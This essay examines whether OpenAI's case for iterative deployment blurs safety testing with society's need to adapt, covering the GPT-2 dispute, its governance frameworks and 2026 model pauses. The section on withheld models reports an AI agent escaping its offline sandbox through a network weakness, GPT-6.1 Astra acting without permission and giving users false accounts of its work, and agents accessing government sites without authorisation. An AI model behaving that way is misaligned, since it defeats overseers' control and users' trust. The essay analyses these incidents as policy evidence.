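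Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He said the GPT-2 release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, since OpenAI released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He added that none of this rested on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

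His larger complaint was that the 2025 statement put the burden of proof on people who raised concerns, treating those concerns as alarmist unless someone had "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

The 2019 report supports Brundage's account of the history. It attributes the delay to the risk of misuse and the need to study larger models, and does not cite a sudden AGI as a reason. He co-wrote the report, so it is not independent confirmation, but it predates the dispute by six years. Other people at OpenAI may privately have thought of GPT-2 as practice for something bigger.

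In 2026 Altman moved partway towards Brundage's view, crediting the GPT-2 episode with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, but he also called the original fear "a misplaced worry". He may have meant that GPT-2 turned out not to be very dangerous, and there is good evidence for that, because the full weights had been public for more than six years. It doesn't follow that OpenAI should not have waited, if he also meant that.

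Suppose that in early 2019 there was a 5% chance that immediate release would do 100 units of harm, and that delay would prevent half of that harm but have a downside equal to 1 unit. Waiting would be the right decision, because it would prevent 2.5 units of harm on average. Yet there would be a 95% chance that nothing bad would have happened either way, and people would then look back on the worry as misplaced.

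The burden of proof matters a great deal when evidence is scarce. In the earlier example, a release brings a benefit of 10 if the system is safe and a loss of 200 if it is harmful, so immediate release is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below about 4.8%. A company that refused to wait unless it was 90% sure of harm would release every system with a chance of harm between 4.8% and 90%. The problem gets worse if the company expects most of its evidence of danger to come from release, because it would then have to release a system to get the evidence that could have stopped the release.

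OpenAI's statements don't fully support this fear. In the same 2025 statement, it wrote that "the best time to act is before risks fully materialize", and that it seeks to study dangerous behaviours even when it can't observe them in the real world. In his 2026 text, Altman promises caution under uncertainty, with looser limits as evidence comes in, which places the burden of proof on the case for release. Brundage had reason to object to the tone of the GPT-2 passage, but OpenAI had not adopted the rule he feared.

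### Does the reason shift with the objection?

When OpenAI has answered critics of its releases, it has mostly addressed the concerns they raised. Some people thought that releasing ChatGPT was bad for AGI safety, and the company replied in 2025 that if progress is continuous, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". When Robinson said that iterative deployment guarantees failures, the company's spokesperson talked about what OpenAI could safely manage and did not appeal to society's need for time.

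Altman's interview with Politico comes closest to a shift. He defended tolerating some hacks and scams, which are forms of misuse that OpenAI's safeguards are supposed to reduce, while society works out how to be resilient. But he was answering a question about how OpenAI differed from Anthropic, not an argument that releases fail to teach the company about safety. His two uses of "gradual iterative deployment" at the 2023 conference don't fit the definition either, because nobody challenged him between them.

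The charge that OpenAI changes its reason under pressure is still unproven. A good test would be a direct exchange in which someone put both objections to the company. Alexander's complaint that nobody had adapted to ChatGPT before GPT-4 came out would have suited such an exchange, but he made it on his blog, where OpenAI had no duty to reply.

### Is there a condition for waiting until society is ready?

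OpenAI's formal rules for holding back models depend on what the models can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for models whose capabilities reach the High or Critical level. An internal group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards to require. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. A hospital or bank regulator that needed more time would have no formal part in this process.

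OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. The framework lists the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, all of which come from misuse or misalignment. It does not list disruption from systems that work as intended, although OpenAI's 2025 statement had named societal disruption as one of three broad kinds of failure.

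Society's preparation could still count indirectly under the rules. The harm a model can do depends partly on the defences against it, so better defences could count as reducing its risk. OpenAI came close to saying this in its 2024 comment, when it wrote that making the release of a severely dangerous model's weights safer may depend on "increasing the resilience of the external environment". It did not say how resilient that environment would have to be.

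OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also covers the case where another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a release affects the two reasons differently. It gives OpenAI little evidence about whether its own model is safe. But institutions would already be facing the capability, so further delay by OpenAI would give them less extra time to prepare than it would have before the release.

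Two of the company's general statements come closer to a condition based on society's readiness. In 2023 OpenAI said it would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the downsides, including social and economic disruption, came to outweigh the benefits. In 2026 Altman wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments to make sure serious "alignment, safety, or societal problems" were sufficiently solved before it went further.

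These are real concessions by OpenAI that an unprepared society could be a reason to wait, but neither includes a measure of readiness or names anyone who would judge it. The High level is more definite, because testers can check whether a model has reached it. A comparable rule for adaptation, which OpenAI has not published, might hold back a model with stronger hacking abilities until maintainers had patched half of the serious flaws already reported to them. Outsiders could then check whether OpenAI had followed the rule.

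### Why OpenAI has held models back

In August 2026 OpenAI paused some work on its models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* quotes Altman as saying that the company had always promised to act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Four days earlier, Anthropic had said that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. The companies reached opposite decisions, but both defended them in terms of whether their safeguards were good enough.

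A second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to work offline during training used a weakness in the network's address system to reach a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company then suspended training, evaluations and the use of tools for its most powerful models. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident it had fixed the problem.

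That incident involved a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. The company withdrew that plan for a separate reason: its tests found that GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave users false accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

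The model had also improved in one respect, by giving up less easily on difficult tasks. Mint reports that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised action. The company had reason to be wary. In *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, Kumari describes how agents in the evaluation that led to the break-in at Hugging Face kept searching for ways to complete tasks that had no known solution.

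OpenAI could have argued that a small release of GPT-6.1 Astra would teach it more about these faults. Instead it cancelled the release, and the news came the day before its annual developers' conference. The safety-evidence rationale limits developers in this way, because a developer that says it is gathering evidence must act when the evidence is unfavorable. OpenAI's own tests had found the faults, so it did not need to learn about them from customers.

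| Decision | Stated ground | Kind of concern |
|---|---|---|
| Larger versions of GPT-2 withheld, 2019 | Fear of misuse and time to study it | Mainly safety evidence, with some adaptation |
| Some model work paused, August 2026 | Capabilities ahead of safety and alignment | Safety evidence |
| GPT-6 Astra limited to businesses at first, September 2026 | Time for them to repair vulnerabilities | Adaptation |
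| Training of the most powerful models suspended, September 2026 | An agent got past its network limits | Safety evidence |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld, September 2026 | False reports and actions without permission | Safety evidence |

OpenAI has therefore held models back for both reasons. Concern for adaptation has affected who gets a model first, as in the defender-first releases, while safety concerns in 2026 determined whether OpenAI continued training and whether it released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public at all.

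If GPT-6.1 Astra had passed its tests, it would have reached the public within two months of GPT-6 Astra. In the reported explanations, Jain discussed the model's behaviour but not whether schools or employers could absorb another model so soon. According to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, OpenAI had also added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before, and a spokesperson said that more models would follow soon. Even if Sol and Luna were no more capable than Astra and so gave institutions little new to deal with, OpenAI was not slowing the series to let society catch up.

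In the third test, OpenAI accepted the limit that safety evidence imposed, so the worst version of the charge, that it appeals to whichever condition holds, does not fit the record. A company that did that could have released GPT-6.1 Astra and said that people needed to get used to such agents. In the example of 100 release steps, OpenAI looks more like the developer that takes 70 than the one that takes 85. It still gains the difference between 70 and 35, because it can count society's adjustment as a benefit of its policy without waiting for society to adjust.

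### What a slower pace is for

When AI companies' leaders began calling for slower progress in 2026, they mostly asked for time to make the systems safer, although they might have been expected to ask for the time that institutions need to adapt.

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He proposes that developers coordinate to slow down "as needed to build confidence in these measures", while finding ways to keep people involved as AI takes over more of AI research. He expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit progress, because a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what the model is doing.

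Pachocki also fears that "no one is prepared" for the consequences of a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. But the best reason he sees for training much smarter models quickly also involves adaptation, because people will need those models to defend against other AI systems. He warns that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. A slowdown could therefore give institutions more time to adapt while delaying tools that some of them need.

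Amodei asks for time mainly to work on alignment. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it well. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants time to run laboratories more carefully, understand what happens inside models, and test them. The article also reports that Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier".

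Amodei adds that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that more time for public deliberation would be good. But his reason for opposing a slowdown in 2023 shows that safety evidence matters more to him. He questions what anyone would have done with the extra time, since the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. That is a fair objection to a pause for research, but a much weaker one to a pause for regulators and schools, which could have used an extra year to hire staff or change exams.

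*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turns the idea into five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. The first three would check on developers and their systems, and the last two would limit how fast developers move. A law built on these elements could give institutions more time, but only as a side effect unless legislators also tied the pace to how far institutions had adapted.

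Axios reports that Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said pacing is about laboratories having "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, whether they choose to or have to, rather than about a fixed delay. On this view, the wait ends when the laboratory meets the bar, even if hospitals are still securing their systems.

In 2023, OpenAI wrote that slowing down might be important to give society time to adapt, even if the alignment problem did not require it. Pachocki, Amodei and Toner don't deny this, but it isn't the main reason any of them gives for a slower pace. Adaptation has thus been more prominent in OpenAI's explanations of why it releases models than in these arguments for slowing down.

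### Ambiguity and intent

A policy can have several sound reasons, and people who accept them all will naturally mention them together. A hospital may open a new wing one ward at a time both to test the equipment and to train the nurses, and nobody would accuse its managers of deception for giving both reasons in one sentence. We would become suspicious only if they kept opening wards after the equipment had failed or while the nurses were still untrained.

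There are also innocent explanations for why OpenAI has firmer rules about safety than about adaptation. Its staff can test a model, but they can't easily measure how ready a country's schools are. The company is responsible for its own product in a way that it isn't for the courts or the labour market. If it withheld a product because it judged society unready, it would be making a large decision on everyone's behalf. Altman's principles call for democratic processes to settle key questions about AI, so he might reasonably want a public body to set any release condition based on society's readiness. This would explain why OpenAI has not published one, but it would also weaken any claim that its releases already take that readiness into account.

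Some critics go further and allege a motive. Gary Marcus, a retired professor of psychology and neural science, told Nolan that the 2025 statement was "a way to hype AGI" and an excuse for releasing systems without proper testing. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, saw it as part of a push by OpenAI to minimise government oversight. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, said more cautiously that OpenAI gave the impression of "offering potential future justifications for actions" that might not match its past standards.

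None of the three offered evidence of what OpenAI's staff intended, and Brundage asked what the company hoped to achieve without claiming to know. The suspicion of marketing is particularly hard to test because it could explain both withholding models and releasing them. In 2019 critics called OpenAI's refusal to publish GPT-2 a publicity stunt, and in 2025 Marcus said much the same about its defence of releasing models.

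A rough calculation shows that mentioning both reasons together is only weak evidence that a company blends them on purpose. Suppose we start with a 30% chance that it does. If 95% of companies that blend the reasons on purpose would mention both together, and so would 70% of sincere ones, then finding both in one sentence raises the probability only to about 37%. Seeing a company switch reasons when directly challenged would be much stronger evidence. If 40% of companies that blend the reasons on purpose and 5% of sincere ones would do that, seeing it would raise the probability from 30% to about 77%.

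Altman's 2026 text is modest evidence that OpenAI is not blurring the two reasons deliberately. Altman places them under separate principles and points out that iterative deployment is not the company's whole approach to safety. A company that benefited from confusing the two would have little reason to do either. OpenAI has also been open about a less flattering reason for release. In its 2024 comment, it repeated its 2020 explanation that selling access to GPT-3 would help pay for its research, safety and policy work.

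OpenAI's stated reasons for withholding models should be treated with as much caution as its stated reasons for releasing them. When it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from developing new models without additional safeguards, and OpenAI was about to apologise to Australia because its models had accessed government websites without permission. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that the August pause was a legitimate effort but that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without it. OpenAI and Anthropic were also both preparing to sell shares to the public. Any of these pressures could have influenced decisions that the companies attributed to safety alone.

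A developer can gain from this ambiguity without planning to. If its staff sincerely believe in both reasons but write rules only for safety testing, the company gets credit for helping society adapt and remains free to release the next model once its own tests are done. Internal records might show whether anyone at OpenAI wanted that result, but the lack of a rule about adaptation affects schools, hospitals and banks the same way whether or not anyone intended it.
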